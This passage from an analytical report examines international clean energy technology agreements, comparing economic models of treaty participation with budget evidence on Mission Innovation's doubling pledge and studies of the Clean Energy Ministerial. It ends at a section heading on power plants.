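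The example also does not support doubling research budgets. The pact of 16 does better than no pact partly because it spends much less on research, 60 instead of 225. The model can also produce pacts that spend more than countries would separately, but whether more or less spending is better depends on costs that nobody knows in advance.

### Investment and the length of agreements

All these models treat an agreement as a single decision. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, instead model countries that pollute, invest in clean technology and renegotiate over time. A country that has invested heavily can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others will expect it to cut more at the next round. Knowing this, countries invest less beforehand, which economists call a hold-up problem.

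Battaglini and Harstad find that a treaty that also fixes how much each country invests solves the hold-up problem, but that most countries prefer to stay outside it. If the treaty leaves investment out, the hold-up problem returns with every negotiation, and a long agreement becomes valuable because it delays the next one. Only large groups commit to long agreements. A country therefore has a reason to join, because its absence could leave everyone with a short agreement.

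Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) show that this result is fragile by adding a second kind of clean technology, which countries can build quickly. If it is cheap enough, the hold-up problem stops mattering and the incentive to join disappears. Such technology could therefore reduce participation in an emission treaty, although it would also make cuts cheaper for countries that want to make them.

Neither energy forum offers the protection that makes long agreements attractive in this model. Members of the Ministerial, for example, can leave at short notice. The model explains why a long emission treaty might hold better than a short one, but not why officials would keep attending a non-binding forum.

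### Four kinds of technology agreement

A forum of that kind is easier to place in the classification by de Coninck and colleagues, who studied existing agreements as well as theory. They sort technology agreements into four types and compare them on five criteria: effect on emissions, effect on technology, cost-effectiveness, incentives to take part and comply, and ease of administration. The types differ most in their effect on emissions and in how readily governments join.

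| Type | Examples | Incentive to join | Effect on emissions without other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge sharing and coordination | Carbon Sequestration Leadership Forum, Energy Star labelling | High, because it costs little | Usually small |
| RD&D | CERN, ITER fusion reactor | High for basic research, lower close to market | Uncertain |
| Technology transfer | Ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund | High for recipients, dependent on donors | Large only with a lot of money |
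| Mandates, standards and incentives | MARPOL, EU renewables directive | Lower, because it costs more | Potentially large within a sector |

The Carbon Sequestration Leadership Forum, which the United States launched in 2003, is the one of these that most resembles the Ministerial. It grew from 13 members to more than 20, including China and Saudi Arabia, and asked little of them beyond sending delegates to two meetings a year. De Coninck and colleagues found no clear direct effect on carbon capture research, but thought the meetings might build trust among mid-level energy officials, who could talk without the pressure of a negotiation.

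Agreements that involve large sums are easier to break. In July 1980 the United States, Japan and Germany agreed to share the cost of a $1.5 billion plant to turn coal into liquid fuel. Oil prices then stabilised, the Reagan administration cut the budget, and the project ended.

Mission Innovation's doubling pledge is a kind of RD&D agreement, a category that includes mutual promises to expand national programmes. Seven years before the pledge, de Coninck and colleagues warned that it is hard to tell whether research money under such an agreement is additional. They suggested that countries could promise a level of spending, such as a fixed share of GDP, instead of an increase on what they already spent. Mission Innovation's members promised an increase, and each chose its own baseline.

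### High compliance and easy promises

By the mid-1990s several scholars had noticed that states mostly comply with international agreements, even though hardly anyone punishes violations. They concluded that most breaches come from unclear wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and that advice and open reporting are better remedies than sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the observation but not the conclusion. Governments choose which agreements to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

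They compare this to the case of a school board member who wants to know whether orchestra rehearsals matter. She counts mistakes at concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and in a neighbouring district that has not. She finds equally few in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearsed less may have chosen easier music.

Downs and colleagues define an agreement's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They use a model of two trading countries to show why depth should matter. Each country charges a 100 percent tariff, and each would gain by cheating on a deal to lower it. The only deterrent is that the other would then suspend the deal. A suspension of two periods is enough to protect a 5 percent tariff cut. Larger cuts need longer suspensions, because the temptation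 to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. Even the threat of a permanent suspension can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

Actual agreements mostly fit these predictions. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level and let both sides add missiles on submarines. In the 1990s, governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers and at the same time strengthened enforcement by making retaliation against violators almost automatic. Mediterranean governments reached consensus on a pollution plan by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution kept increasing.

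Downs and colleagues also explain the success with oil tankers differently from Barrett. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and detention cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The tipping point and the penalty are hard to separate, since the standard is worth following because ports turn ships away. Barrett's point that the treaty needs no further enforcement holds only after enough ports have agreed to enforce it.

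The ozone treaty is more disputed. Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that it recorded cuts that polluters were ready to make anyway, while de Coninck and colleagues count it as a real success. The strongest evidence that the treaty changed what countries did is its Multilateral Fund. Developing countries had refused to ratify because of the cost, and joined when richer countries agreed to cover it.

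Some deep agreements did work with little enforcement. Treaties at the end of the Cold War eliminated whole classes of missiles and cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent. Downs and colleagues concede there is "no easy answer" to these cases, though they point out that the Soviet system was collapsing, which makes it hard to say what would have happened without the treaties.

Their argument is about agreements to restrain harmful behaviour, such as tariffs or pollution. The two energy forums are not such agreements, but the test of depth still applies to them. The four initiatives that India joined in 2010 required almost no departure from its existing plans, and the Ministerial's attendance rules also require very little. Such a body would be likely to survive whether or not it did any good, so its survival alone is weak evidence that it does.

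Shallow cooperation can still be useful. Governments that share a test for wind turbines all benefit from using it, and none has a reason to cheat. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. This is probably the best argument for the energy forums. If they helped to make clean power cheaper than coal, governments would have less reason to break a promise to cut emissions, and a later, deeper agreement would need less enforcement. But Downs and colleagues doubt that governments know how to bring about such changes deliberately, and a forum would have to show that it had contributed to the fall in the price of clean power.

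### What later evidence can test

The models give several predictions about the two forums:

- **Membership:** governments should stay in bodies that ask little, and should drop or soften costly promises first. A government that left a nearly free forum, as the United States' later decisions might show, would need another explanation.
- **Spending:** if the doubling pledge was shallow, members' research budgets should have grown no faster than their earlier trend or the budgets of similar countries outside the forum.
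- **Leakage:** where anyone can use the results, as with much published AI safety research, some states should stop paying while a smaller group carries on.
- **Deployment:** joint research should spread a technology when buyers want it for its own sake or gain from each other's adoption. Carbon capture should lag behind electric cars.

*International Technology Agreements for Climate Change*, an OECD paper, uses patents from 33 countries between 1970 and 2009 to test whether the IEA's long-running research agreements lead to more joint inventions. It estimates that bringing more countries into the agreements would increase joint inventions by about 90 percent for wind power and fuel cells, and by more for solar panels and carbon capture. This is encouraging for the forums, although more joint inventions need not mean more inventions in total.

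The answers to other questions depend on assumptions that can't be tested within the models. Carraro and Siniscalco assume that when one state leaves a pact, the rest carry on. If the rest would all abandon it instead, the emission pact among the ten states becomes stable, because a leaver's payoff would fall from 6 to 0. The costs and benefits are the same in both versions, so choosing between them requires evidence about how governments actually react. The models also treat each government as a single actor with fixed interests, which leaves out elections like the one that preceded the end of the coal project.

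Real states are also unequal. Suppose the leaky research project is worth 11 to one large state and 2 to each of the other nine. The large state would pay the full cost of 10, and the others could use the results for free. Mission Innovation was closer to this than to a group of ten equal partners, because the United States accounted for so much of its members' spending. Such research can continue after several small members leave, but may not continue if the largest member changes its mind.

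## What budget figures show about the doubling pledge

Mission Innovation's members had hoped to add about $15 billion a year to their combined spending on clean energy research. Even by Mission Innovation's own figures, their annual spending had risen by only $5.8 billion by the end of the first phase, a little under two-fifths of that goal. Mission Innovation also reports a cumulative increase of $18 billion, which adds together the extra spending from all five years.

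Sources disagree on how many members individually kept the promise. Mission Innovation names six countries that doubled their spending: Canada, Chile, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. In 2023, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) counted only one, the United Kingdom, using the figures that governments report to the IEA. ITIF had called for the doubling before governments adopted it.

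### What members reported

Most of the growth came early. Spending was 12.7 percent above members' baselines in the first year, 38.8 percent in the second and 55 percent in the third, according to Mission Innovation's *MI Impact Review* (2019). After four years, combined spending by 18 members had risen about 60 percent, from $8.1 billion to $13 billion.

These later figures probably leave out the United States. The combined baseline had shrunk by $6.9 billion since 2016, close to the American baseline of $6.4 billion. Mission Innovation's list of the largest contributors to the increase also omits the United States, which would have been near the top if it had sent in its figures. China accounts for almost 40 percent of the increase, and the European Commission, Japan and the United Kingdom for 9 percent each.

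The total depends heavily on China's figures, and there is reason for caution about them. In the national reports that Mission Innovation collected in 2019, China's spending rises from 25 billion yuan to 42 billion in three years. The largest item is coal, listed under "cleaner fossil fuels", which rises from 9.1 billion yuan in the baseline to 16.8 billion in the third year, compared with 9.7 billion for renewables that year. Every item in China's table grows by 20 percent between the second year and the third. Budget items rarely all grow at the same rate, so the third-year figures look like estimates scaled up from the year before.

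### How many members doubled

Mission Innovation has published three different lists of members that doubled their spending. The March 2021 list includes Chile, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. A press release three months later, Mission Innovation (2021), adds Canada, Finland and South Korea. The summary of the first phase keeps Canada but drops Finland and South Korea.

The table below compares these lists with ITIF's count. The second column uses national-currency amounts from the 2019 reports, whose data annex has no entries for Japan or Norway.

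| Member | Change from own baseline by third year | Lists that include it (of three) | ITIF's count, 2015–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +155% | 3 | +113% |
| Netherlands | +105% | 3 | +54% |
| Chile | +89% | 3 | –52% |
| Japan | – | 3 | +15% |
| Norway | – | 3 | –1% |
| Canada | +39% | 2 | +56% |
| Finland | +69% | 1 | –41% |
| South Korea | +61% | 1 | +12% |

Much of the gap arises because members chose their own baselines. The Netherlands started from €100 million and reported €205 million three years later. The IEA data cover more of its research and start from $265 million. The increase that doubled the Dutch baseline would raise the IEA one by only about half.

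Finland is a more extreme case. Its baseline of €54.9 million was roughly a fifth of its public energy research spending in the IEA data. The spending Finland counted toward the pledge grew by more than two-thirds in three years, while its total public energy research spending fell from $321 million in 2015 to $189 million in 2020, according to ITIF. Finland may have moved money from other research into the programmes it counted, or cut programmes it had never counted.

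The IEA figures are also imperfect, because governments sometimes change what they report. Japan's data include its environment ministry only from 2018, when the ministry made up 13 percent of the total, according to the IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets* (2026). Adding a ministry of that size raises the total by about 15 percent, as much as the entire increase ITIF counted for Japan. If the ministry's share was similar in 2020, Japan's other energy research spending had hardly changed in five years. Japan therefore seems unlikely to have doubled its spending, unless that spending is defined narrowly.

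Two ITIF reports give opposite results for Chile. The earlier one, *Mission Critical*, listed it among four countries that had doubled their spending, along with the United Kingdom and two countries outside Mission Innovation. The 2023 count shows Chile's spending falling by about half, from $13 million in 2015 to $6 million in 2020. These amounts are so small that a single project could probably change the result.

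Whether a country met the pledge also depends on the final year chosen. ITIF used 2020, but ministers had spoken of reaching $30 billion by 2021. In ITIF's tables, Dutch spending reached $563 million in 2021, more than twice the 2015 figure, then fell to $365 million in 2022. The Netherlands records grants when it awards them, so one large round of awards can sharply raise a single year's total. On these figures the Netherlands briefly met the goal, but ITIF does not count it among the countries that reached it late.

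ITIF does count Spain, from 2021, and France, from 2022, but the data don't support either case well. Spain's spending appears to rise almost eightfold in one year, from $149 million to $1,157 million, but until 2020 its data covered only two funding agencies. France's spending appears to rise by 87 percent between 2021 and 2022. France has since smoothed the figures of one large research body, whose reported spending had varied widely from year to year, and the IEA's latest table shows the national total rising by only 7 percent.

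Mexico is not on any of the lists, although it reported spending 946 million pesos in its second year, up from a baseline of 361 million. Mission Innovation may have left it out because it did not join the second phase.

The United Kingdom therefore doubled its spending on either count, and the Netherlands can reasonably claim to have done so. For the other countries that Mission Innovation names, whether spending doubled depends on the baseline.

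### 16 percent or 27 percent

ITIF's best-known finding is that spending rose by only 16 percent between 2015 and 2020. Its press release, *Most Nations Woefully Underinvest in Clean Energy Innovation Despite Pledges* (2023), mistakenly calls this an increase in "collective spending". ITIF's table shows combined spending rising 27 percent, from $21.1 billion to $26.8 billion in 2022 dollars adjusted for purchasing power.

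The 16 percent is an unweighted average of the percentage changes in the table's 20 rows. Chile's cut of $7 million, or 52 percent, lowers this average by 2.6 percentage points, while the American increase of $2.4 billion, or 36 percent, raises it by only 1.8 points.

Two of the 20 rows are for Belgium and Spain, which were not members during the first phase. Without them, the average is 15 percent and the combined increase is still 27 percent.

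The average is the better guide to how a typical member did, since each government had promised to double its own budget, while the combined figure is better for judging how much more money went into research. The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom provided 71 percent of the increase, and spending fell in six of the countries in the table.

ITIF found no data for China, India, Morocco, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, so its total leaves them out and relies on the United States. Mission Innovation's total relies on China and probably leaves out the United States. The two increases, 60 percent and 27 percent, therefore cover different groups of countries and use different definitions of research.

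This also makes it hard to say whether an earlier forecast was right. In 2018 Colin Cunliff, an ITIF analyst, projected that members' spending would rise by about 50 percent in five years, "a far cry from doubling", as reported in Axios' *Energy research and development pledges are falling short*. Cunliff measured members' spending against their own baselines. On that measure, spending rose slightly more than he projected, but on the IEA data it rose about half as much as he projected.

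ITIF prefers to measure spending as a share of GDP, because a growing economy makes a larger budget easier to afford. This measure changes the order of countries considerably. The United Kingdom more than doubled its share but started so low that it ranked only 13th of 20 in 2020, at 0.049 percent of GDP. Finland cut its share by almost half and still ranked third. The less a government already spends on research, the less it has to add to keep a promise to double.

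### Congress and the American budget

American spending rose by 36 percent between 2015 and 2020, from $6.9 billion to $9.3 billion in ITIF's table. That rise accounted for 43 percent of the combined increase. For most of that period, the United States was in the process of leaving the Paris Agreement. President Trump announced the withdrawal in June 2017, and it took effect in November 2020.

Congress was mainly responsible for the increase. The Trump administration repeatedly proposed deep cuts to energy research, including abolishing ARPA-E, the Energy Department's agency for high-risk projects. Congress kept the agency and gave it more money. The funds available to the department's science and energy innovation offices grew from $12.1 billion in 2017 to $16.1 billion in 2021, according to *DOE's 2025 in Review* (Kizer, Smith and colleagues, 2026). These amounts include basic science,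 so they are not directly comparable with ITIF's.

The research budget grew under a president who wanted to cut it. This is good evidence that research spending can survive a government's retreat from an emission pledge. It is weaker evidence that Mission Innovation made a difference, because Congress had never made the doubling pledge and the Senate had been reluctant to fund it in 2016.

The exact size of the American increase is also uncertain. Under three presidents, the United States has sent the IEA no official figures for any year after 2015. The IEA used to fill the gap with its own estimates, but it has removed them from the country tables and now uses some of them only to calculate group totals. ITIF therefore had no official IEA figure for 2020 for the United States, the largest spender in its table.

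### Spending since 2020

Worldwide public spending on energy research kept growing after the doubling pledge expired. It rose by an average of 10 percent a year for seven years and peaked in 2023, according to the IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026). At that rate, spending would have nearly doubled between 2016 and 2023, so governments may have come close to the original goal about two years late. However, the IEA's total includes countries outside Mission Innovation and some research on fossil fuels.

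Part of the growth comes from wider coverage. The IEA recently raised its figure for EU spending in 2023 from $2.9 billion to $9.2 billion, a change equal to around a tenth of the world total. The new figure includes the EU's full contribution to the ITER fusion reactor, which the old one left out, and awards from the EU's Innovation Fund. Some of these awards support factories for early commercial products or pay for hydrogen that companies have yet to produce. The IEA classes them as research and demonstration but acknowledges that they differ from ordinary research grants.

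Spending fell in 2024, and the IEA estimates that it fell by another 2 percent in 2025, to $55 billion. It fell because the EU had made unusually large awards in 2023 and because the United States cut its budget. The figures for 2024 and 2025 may rise once the EU has signed its later awards.

Spending by IEA member countries is now about 0.05 percent of their GDP, half what it was in 1980, when governments were responding to the oil crisis. IEA analysts estimate that China's public spending is on par with Europe's and equals about 0.07 percent of China's GDP.

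Mission Innovation's second phase has no spending target, and members' energy research budgets have diverged. Between 2021 and 2024, they grew by more than a third after inflation in the United Kingdom, Canada and Norway, and fell by more than half in Australia. Mission Innovation says members' spending in its priority areas rose by 7 percent, or $0.75 billion, after the second phase began. That implies a starting total of about $10.7 billion, much less than the $27 billion that ITIF found for 2021, so the members are again measuring only a selected part of their research.

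### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

The federal energy research budget fell by 8 percent in 2025, according to the IEA. More seriously, the Energy Department cancelled 345 awards worth $11.1 billion that year, using money that Congress had already approved. It selected 30 new ones worth $3.6 billion, nearly all of it for nuclear power. About a fifth of the department's staff left under a resignation programme. The award and staffing figures come from Kizer and colleagues at the EFI Foundation, a research organisation that former energy secretary Ernest Moniz founded and leads.

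For the 2026 budget, the White House proposed much deeper cuts. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned about the effect on other countries in *World Will Miss U.S. Investments in Energy RD&D*. The United States had long paid for a disproportionate share of the world's research on energy efficiency and basic science. The EU put a quarter of its money into hydrogen and fuel cells, compared with 3 percent for the United States. When countries specialise like this, a change in one government's priorities can leave a whole field short of money.

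Congress rejected most of the proposal, much as it had during Trump's first term. It gave the department's science and energy innovation offices $14.6 billion, 3 percent less than in 2025 but 43 percent more than the White House had requested. It also barred the department from cancelling awards simply because they no longer fit its priorities.

But this time an approved budget was a poor guide to what the department would spend. Its science and energy innovation offices had about $80 billion available in 2025, including large sums left over from the 2021 infrastructure law. They obligated, or made legally binding commitments to pay out, only 2 percent of it, about $1.6 billion. Between 2017 and 2021 the same offices had obligated nearly 90 percent of a much smaller budget each year. The 2025 figure is an estimate and looks too low to include the national laboratories, which normally receive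 several billion dollars a year and kept operating. Even so, the contrast with earlier years is large.

Congress was able to protect American energy research in Trump's first term because the Department of Energy kept spending the money Congress gave it. According to Kizer and colleagues, it was still an open question in February 2026 whether the Supreme Court would let the administration withhold such funds. If the administration can withhold them, research money is much less secure against a change of president than it appears from the figures for 2015 to 2020.

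### What budget totals cannot measure

Even perfectly accurate budget figures would leave out much of what Mission Innovation was meant to achieve. One of its aims was to reduce duplication, which could lower total spending. Suppose two governments each plan to spend 50 on similar test facilities, then agree to build one and share it. Their combined spending falls from 100 to 50, which would look like a failure to invest even though their researchers lose little or nothing.

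Mission Innovation reports that its members put $1.6 billion into 157 new international collaborations between 2015 and 2021. That is a modest share of the cumulative increase in spending, about 9 percent. The figures do not show whether the partners avoided repeating each other's work.

The totals also do not show why spending rose. A government might have spent more because of the pledge, because of an existing domestic plan, or because its legislature overruled it, as in the United States.

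The quality of research is even harder to judge from budgets. Mission Innovation credits national investments with supporting nearly 1,500 innovations that could avoid more than 21 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2030, but only "if fully deployed". The tonnage is an estimate of potential, so it can include projects that never leave the laboratory.

Studies of older American programmes better show what useful research is worth. The IEA reports that several programmes together produced economic benefits at least three times their cost, while work on geothermal energy, wind power and efficient buildings returned hundreds of dollars for every dollar spent. With differences that large, the choice of projects can matter more than the size of the budget. Evaluators needed decades to measure these benefits, and most of the research that Mission Innovation's members funded in the first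 phase is too recent for that.

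## What country studies find about joining and spending

Mission Innovation's members raised their research budgets by much less than they had hoped, and budget totals can't show whether the increases would have happened without it. Several political scientists have looked for causes by comparing governments with each other and over time. *Energy innovation funding and institutions in major economies* (Meckling, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2022), the main study of spending, covers China, France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States from 2000 to 2018. Other researchers have studied why governments joined the Clean Energy Ministerial and how they chose among its workstreams.

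### Crisis, cooperation and competition

Meckling and colleagues compiled two datasets. One tracks public spending on energy research, development and demonstration in China, India and IEA member countries. The other lists 57 public institutions that work on energy innovation in eight economies, such as ARPA-E in the United States and the Carbon Trust in the United Kingdom. They used the data to test three possible reasons for spending more: economic crisis, cooperation through Mission Innovation, and competition from China's clean energy industry. They also looked at how officials justified new spending in government reports, according to the University of Cambridge, where one of them works.

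Between 2001 and 2018, annual public spending on energy research in the eight economies, excluding India, rose from $10.9 billion to $20.1 billion. The table's dollar amounts for each kind of energy are calculated from the percentage shares in the Cambridge account.

| | 2001 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New clean energy | 46%, about $5.0 billion | 63%, about $12.7 billion | about +150% |
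| Nuclear | 42%, about $4.6 billion | 24%, about $4.8 billion | about +5% |
| The rest, mainly fossil fuels | 12%, about $1.3 billion | 13%, about $2.6 billion | about +100% |
| All energy research | $10.9 billion | $20.1 billion | +84% |

"New clean" energy here means renewables, hydrogen fuel cells, energy efficiency and storage. Nuclear research received about as much money in 2018 as in 2001, but its share of spending fell, so Cambridge's statement that new clean energy grew at the expense of nuclear power is true only of the shares. China's spending on fossil fuel research rose from $90 million to $1,673 million, according to UC Berkeley's *New Study Examines Drivers of Government Investment in Energy Innovation*. This increase is larger than the total increase in the table's third row, so the other six countries probably cut their combined spending on fossil fuel research.

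After the 2008 financial crash, governments' stimulus packages were associated with more research on fossil fuels and nuclear power, but not with a statistically significant rise in clean energy research. This is surprising because the American stimulus law of 2009 put $90 billion into clean energy, though not all of that money was for research.

An oil crisis gives governments a direct reason to look for alternatives to oil. They sharply increased energy research after the 1973 embargo, then cut it through the 1980s. *A familiar crisis, a familiar mistake* (OECD, 2026) reports that total government research spending in OECD countries nearly tripled after inflation between 1981 and 2024, while energy research spending only recently returned to its 1981 level. Some benefits of the early research outlasted the cuts. The OECD partly credits it for the fall in the cost of large solar installations,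 from about $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.69 in 2024. Oil prices don't explain the more recent growth in clean energy research, which continued when oil got cheaper after 2008.

Competition with China coincided with gradual growth in spending on clean energy research. China increased its own spending by at least 10 percent in every year but one between 2003 and 2014. Officials elsewhere increasingly cited the Chinese threat to justify their programmes, including Germany's support for electric vehicles. The share of public research institutions with competitiveness and economic growth as a stated goal rose by 14 percentage points after 2014. Governments also set up more partnerships with business, but the new agencies managed only a fraction of the research money.

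Competition can also reduce research spending. Chinese manufacturers drove many American and European solar companies out of business, and the American and European governments then spent less on solar research for several years, as Meckling described in Cipher News' *Global ‘coopetition’ accelerates public investment in energy innovation* (2022). Onshore wind equipment is harder to ship than solar panels, and research spending on onshore wind rose when Chinese firms entered the market. Competition apparently encourages research only while a country still has an industry to defend.

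Cooperation through Mission Innovation was associated with a sudden rise in spending after the 2015 pledge, which Meckling and colleagues call "punctuated change". Cambridge reports that the increases were significant and lasted at least three years, the longest period that data ending in 2018 could show, but it does not give their size.

### Did the pledge cause the rise?

All eight economies helped found Mission Innovation on the same day, so comparing them with each other can't separate the effect of the pledge from anything else that affected them all at about the same time. The Paris Agreement came the following month, and Meckling and colleagues identify 2014, the year before the pledge, as the year China became a major competitor across a range of clean technologies. With three years of spending data, it is hard to tell a response to the pledge from a response to Chinese competition.

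Countries outside Mission Innovation would make a better comparison, and the funding dataset includes some because not every IEA member joined. If their spending grew just as quickly after 2015, the pledge probably made little difference. An earlier ITIF report offers some evidence for this. It found that two countries outside Mission Innovation had doubled their research spending, though two countries are too few to settle the question.

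Governments may also have joined because they already planned to spend more. Suppose a government spends 100 on clean energy research in 2015 and has already decided to spend 130 by 2018. It signs the pledge because signing requires no change to its plan, and then spends the 130. Comparing the two years would suggest that the pledge raised spending by 30, when it had no effect. If the government had planned to spend 120 and the pledge led it to spend 130, the effect would be 10. Researchers could distinguish these cases only by knowing what the government planned before the pledge.

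Some governments cited Mission Innovation in official documents as their reason for expanding clean energy funding. This is probably the best evidence of a causal effect, because it suggests that officials used the pledge to argue for money. But a minister who had already decided to spend more would also have had reason to cite the pledge. A budget that officials drafted before November 2015 and raised afterwards would be more convincing evidence.

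The evidence that joining Mission Innovation raised spending is weakest for the United States, the largest spender. Congress, which had not made the pledge, increased the research budget even though the president wanted to cut it. Meckling himself credits competition with China for bringing the two parties together on clean energy research. Wittstock (2024), in *The Political Economy of American Clean Energy Innovation*, traces American support to worries about energy security and to military demand for alternative energy in the early 2000s, over a decade before Mission Innovation. Neither explanation rules out some influence from the pledge, but American spending could well have grown without it.

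There may not have been a sudden rise at all. In *From fossil to low carbon*, Zhang, Gallagher and colleagues (2021) combined figures from the IEA, Mission Innovation and national governments for 2000 to 2018, and found that public spending on clean energy research worldwide rose steeply until 2009 and then levelled off. The disagreement may be partly due to definitions. Zhang and colleagues count carbon capture as clean energy, whereas the Cambridge account groups it with fossil fuels. If governments cut carbon capture projects while spending more on batteries, Zhang's series would stay flat while the Cambridge series rose. Zhang and colleagues also cover more countries, so stagnation in smaller ones could hide some growth in the largest.

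Published claims about cause are stronger in sources further from the research. Meckling and colleagues write in their abstract that cooperation "is associated with" the rise in spending, which is the wording the evidence supports. According to the Cambridge account, Mission Innovation "did lead to" increases. In Cipher News, whose funder Breakthrough Energy is a partner of Mission Innovation, the interplay of cooperation and competition was "the driving factor".

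### Significant growth and a missed target

In 2023, ITIF judged that Mission Innovation had been "mostly talk with little action". Gallagher and Myslikova called it a success in *The Important Outcomes of Mission Innovation* (September 2020), although they acknowledged that members had missed the target. They reported that members' clean energy research spending had risen almost 40 percent since 2015. Meckling and colleagues also found that spending had increased significantly but that members had missed the target.

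These findings are compatible, partly because a statistically "significant" rise is one that chance alone is unlikely to explain, and such a rise can still be far too small to double a budget. Doubling a budget in five years takes growth of about 15 percent a year. At 7 percent a year, it grows by 40 percent in the same time, which is a real increase but well short of the promised doubling.

Meckling wrote that the large economies together increased their funding significantly but smaller ones did not. That helps explain why ITIF's average increase, which counts every country equally, was only 16 percent.

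The studies also measure different things. ITIF counted all public energy research, while Meckling and colleagues looked separately at the new clean part. If a government's energy research budget grows from 100 to 110 while the clean part grows from 50 to 65, clean energy research rises 30 percent but the total rises only 10 percent. The increase in clean research is real, but a third of it comes from cutting other energy research. Mission Innovation's baselines had a similar problem, because members could also meet a target by moving money.

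Gallagher and Myslikova go further, citing estimates that the cost of one common type of solar panel fell by 57 percent between 2015 and 2020 and that offshore wind power became 24 percent cheaper. Mission Innovation can hardly have caused much of this in five years. The paper by Zhang and colleagues, which Gallagher and Myslikova co-wrote, cites research showing that public money for clean energy can take up to ten years to produce published results, and that those results can take more than another decade to lead to patents. The price cuts must owe far more to earlier research and mass production, and any price cuts resulting from the pledge would mostly arrive in the 2030s or later.

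### Why governments joined the Clean Energy Ministerial

The Ministerial never asked its members to raise their budgets, so the evidence about it concerns participation rather than spending. In *The Clean Energy Ministerial*, Tosun and Rinscheid (2020) examined why five members (Australia, Brazil, Canada, China and the United Arab Emirates) joined and how far each took part in the forum's initiatives.

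They find that governments joined partly because of American leadership and partly because of what they expected to gain from membership, with the balance varying by country. This fits how the forum began, when the American energy secretary personally invited governments to a meeting that asked very little of them. But all five governments accepted the invitation. Testing whether these two reasons made the difference would require comparing them with governments that declined, and few did in 2010. The reasons governments joined also may not be reasons to stay. The Asia-Pacific Partnership, an earlier technology pact, also had American leadership, and it closed in 2011.

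Tosun and Rinscheid then compared how much each government took part over time. In policy research, a response is proportionate if its size fits the problem. Participation by Australia, Canada and China changed proportionately, while Brazil and the United Arab Emirates each had isolated changes that were out of proportion. Canada announced in December 2011 that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol but stayed in the Ministerial.

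They conclude from this that climate clubs, small voluntary groups of governments that work on climate problems, discourage their members from "sustained policy under-reactions". On this view, a member government might neglect the forum for a while but would find it awkward to keep doing so. This is plausible because ministers meet every year, and it is embarrassing to have nothing to report.

The evidence for it is thin, however. Tosun and Rinscheid measured effort by participation in the Ministerial's own initiatives, and a government can send experts to many workshops without changing anything at home. Studying five members also can't show what those governments would have done if they hadn't joined. Members could be compared with the 26 other countries that now take part in workstreams without being members. If membership itself discourages inaction, members should return to work after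 a quiet period more reliably than these countries do.

Research on other climate clubs gives further reason for caution. Unger, in *Climate club politics* (2026), reviewed 136 publications and found little evidence that existing clubs speed up climate policy. Most of the academic work in the review is economic, and much of it models clubs that don't exist. One of the few studies of real clubs looked at the Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose members promise to stop burning coal for power. Most members either used no coal when they joined or were already far along in phasing it out. Counting coal-free members would therefore make the alliance look very effective even if it had not changed any member's policy.

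Unger suggests that governments like these clubs because they are voluntary and rarely conflict with priorities at home. This would explain why the Ministerial keeps its members and why membership may not change them much. The review still credits clubs with useful work in sharing knowledge, training officials and supporting policymaking. The effect of that work on emissions is very hard to measure.

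### Which work members choose, and who leads it

A government that belongs to the Ministerial still has to decide which workstreams to join. Tosun and Rinscheid (2023), in *What drives engagement in the Clean Energy Ministerial?*, looked for domestic conditions that predicted participation in 12 initiatives. They found that no single condition explained it equally well in all 12, and that the conditions that mattered differed by initiative.

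That result could hide opposite effects in different initiatives. If countries with a lot of coal tended to join work on carbon capture and avoid work on solar power, coal would predict participation in both, but a study that combined all the initiatives might find that it had no effect. Tosun and Rinscheid recommend paying closer attention to the features of each initiative. The same advice applies to counts of how many workstreams a government has joined, which give a simple exchange of information the same weight as a demanding technical project. But with fewer than 30 members, any pattern within a single initiative depends on a handful of governments and could easily be a coincidence.

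The two studies are reasonably consistent. A government can join the forum for general reasons, such as an American invitation, and then choose what to do there based on more specific interests. Since members can ignore any workstream that doesn't suit them, their participation mostly reflects what they already wanted to work on.

American leadership mattered more for bringing governments together than for running the work. Tosun, Heinz-Fischer and Luo (2023), in *Who takes the lead?*, recorded who led workstreams in the Ministerial from 2013 to 2022 and in Mission Innovation from 2017 to 2022, then statistically grouped governments with similar records. In Mission Innovation, the European Commission led more than the United States did. Germany, the United Kingdom, Italy, the Netherlands and Denmark were also especially active across the two forums.

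The United States spent the most on research in Mission Innovation, but another government did the most to organise joint work. If the United States stopped taking part, the other members would lose access to a large share of the research but could keep most of the joint programmes running.

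## What the programmes did for deployment

A government's record of joining workstreams is weak evidence of whether they put more clean technology into use. Some of the Clean Energy Ministerial's early promises can be checked more directly. Its initiatives were supposed to make 500 power plants unnecessary by 2030. The Department of Energy also promised in 2010 that they would bring solar lanterns or other improved energy services to more than 10 million people by 2015. Participating countries would also be on course to have 20 million electric vehicles by 2020 if they met their own targets.

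The world had about 26 million electric vehicles by the end of 2022, according to the Clean Energy Ministerial, roughly 16 million of them bought in the previous two years. The total at the end of 2020 was therefore about 10 million, half the promised number. Sales then grew quickly, and the total passed 20 million during 2022.

Lefton and Light (2012), in *Working Together for Global Clean Energy*, reported that the lantern programme had helped to sell 500,000 off-grid lighting systems in Africa. At five people per system, that would be 2.5 million people, a quarter of the goal with three years left. The sales also counted towards the target of another programme, Lighting Africa, so the credit would have to be split between the two.

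### The growing number of power plants

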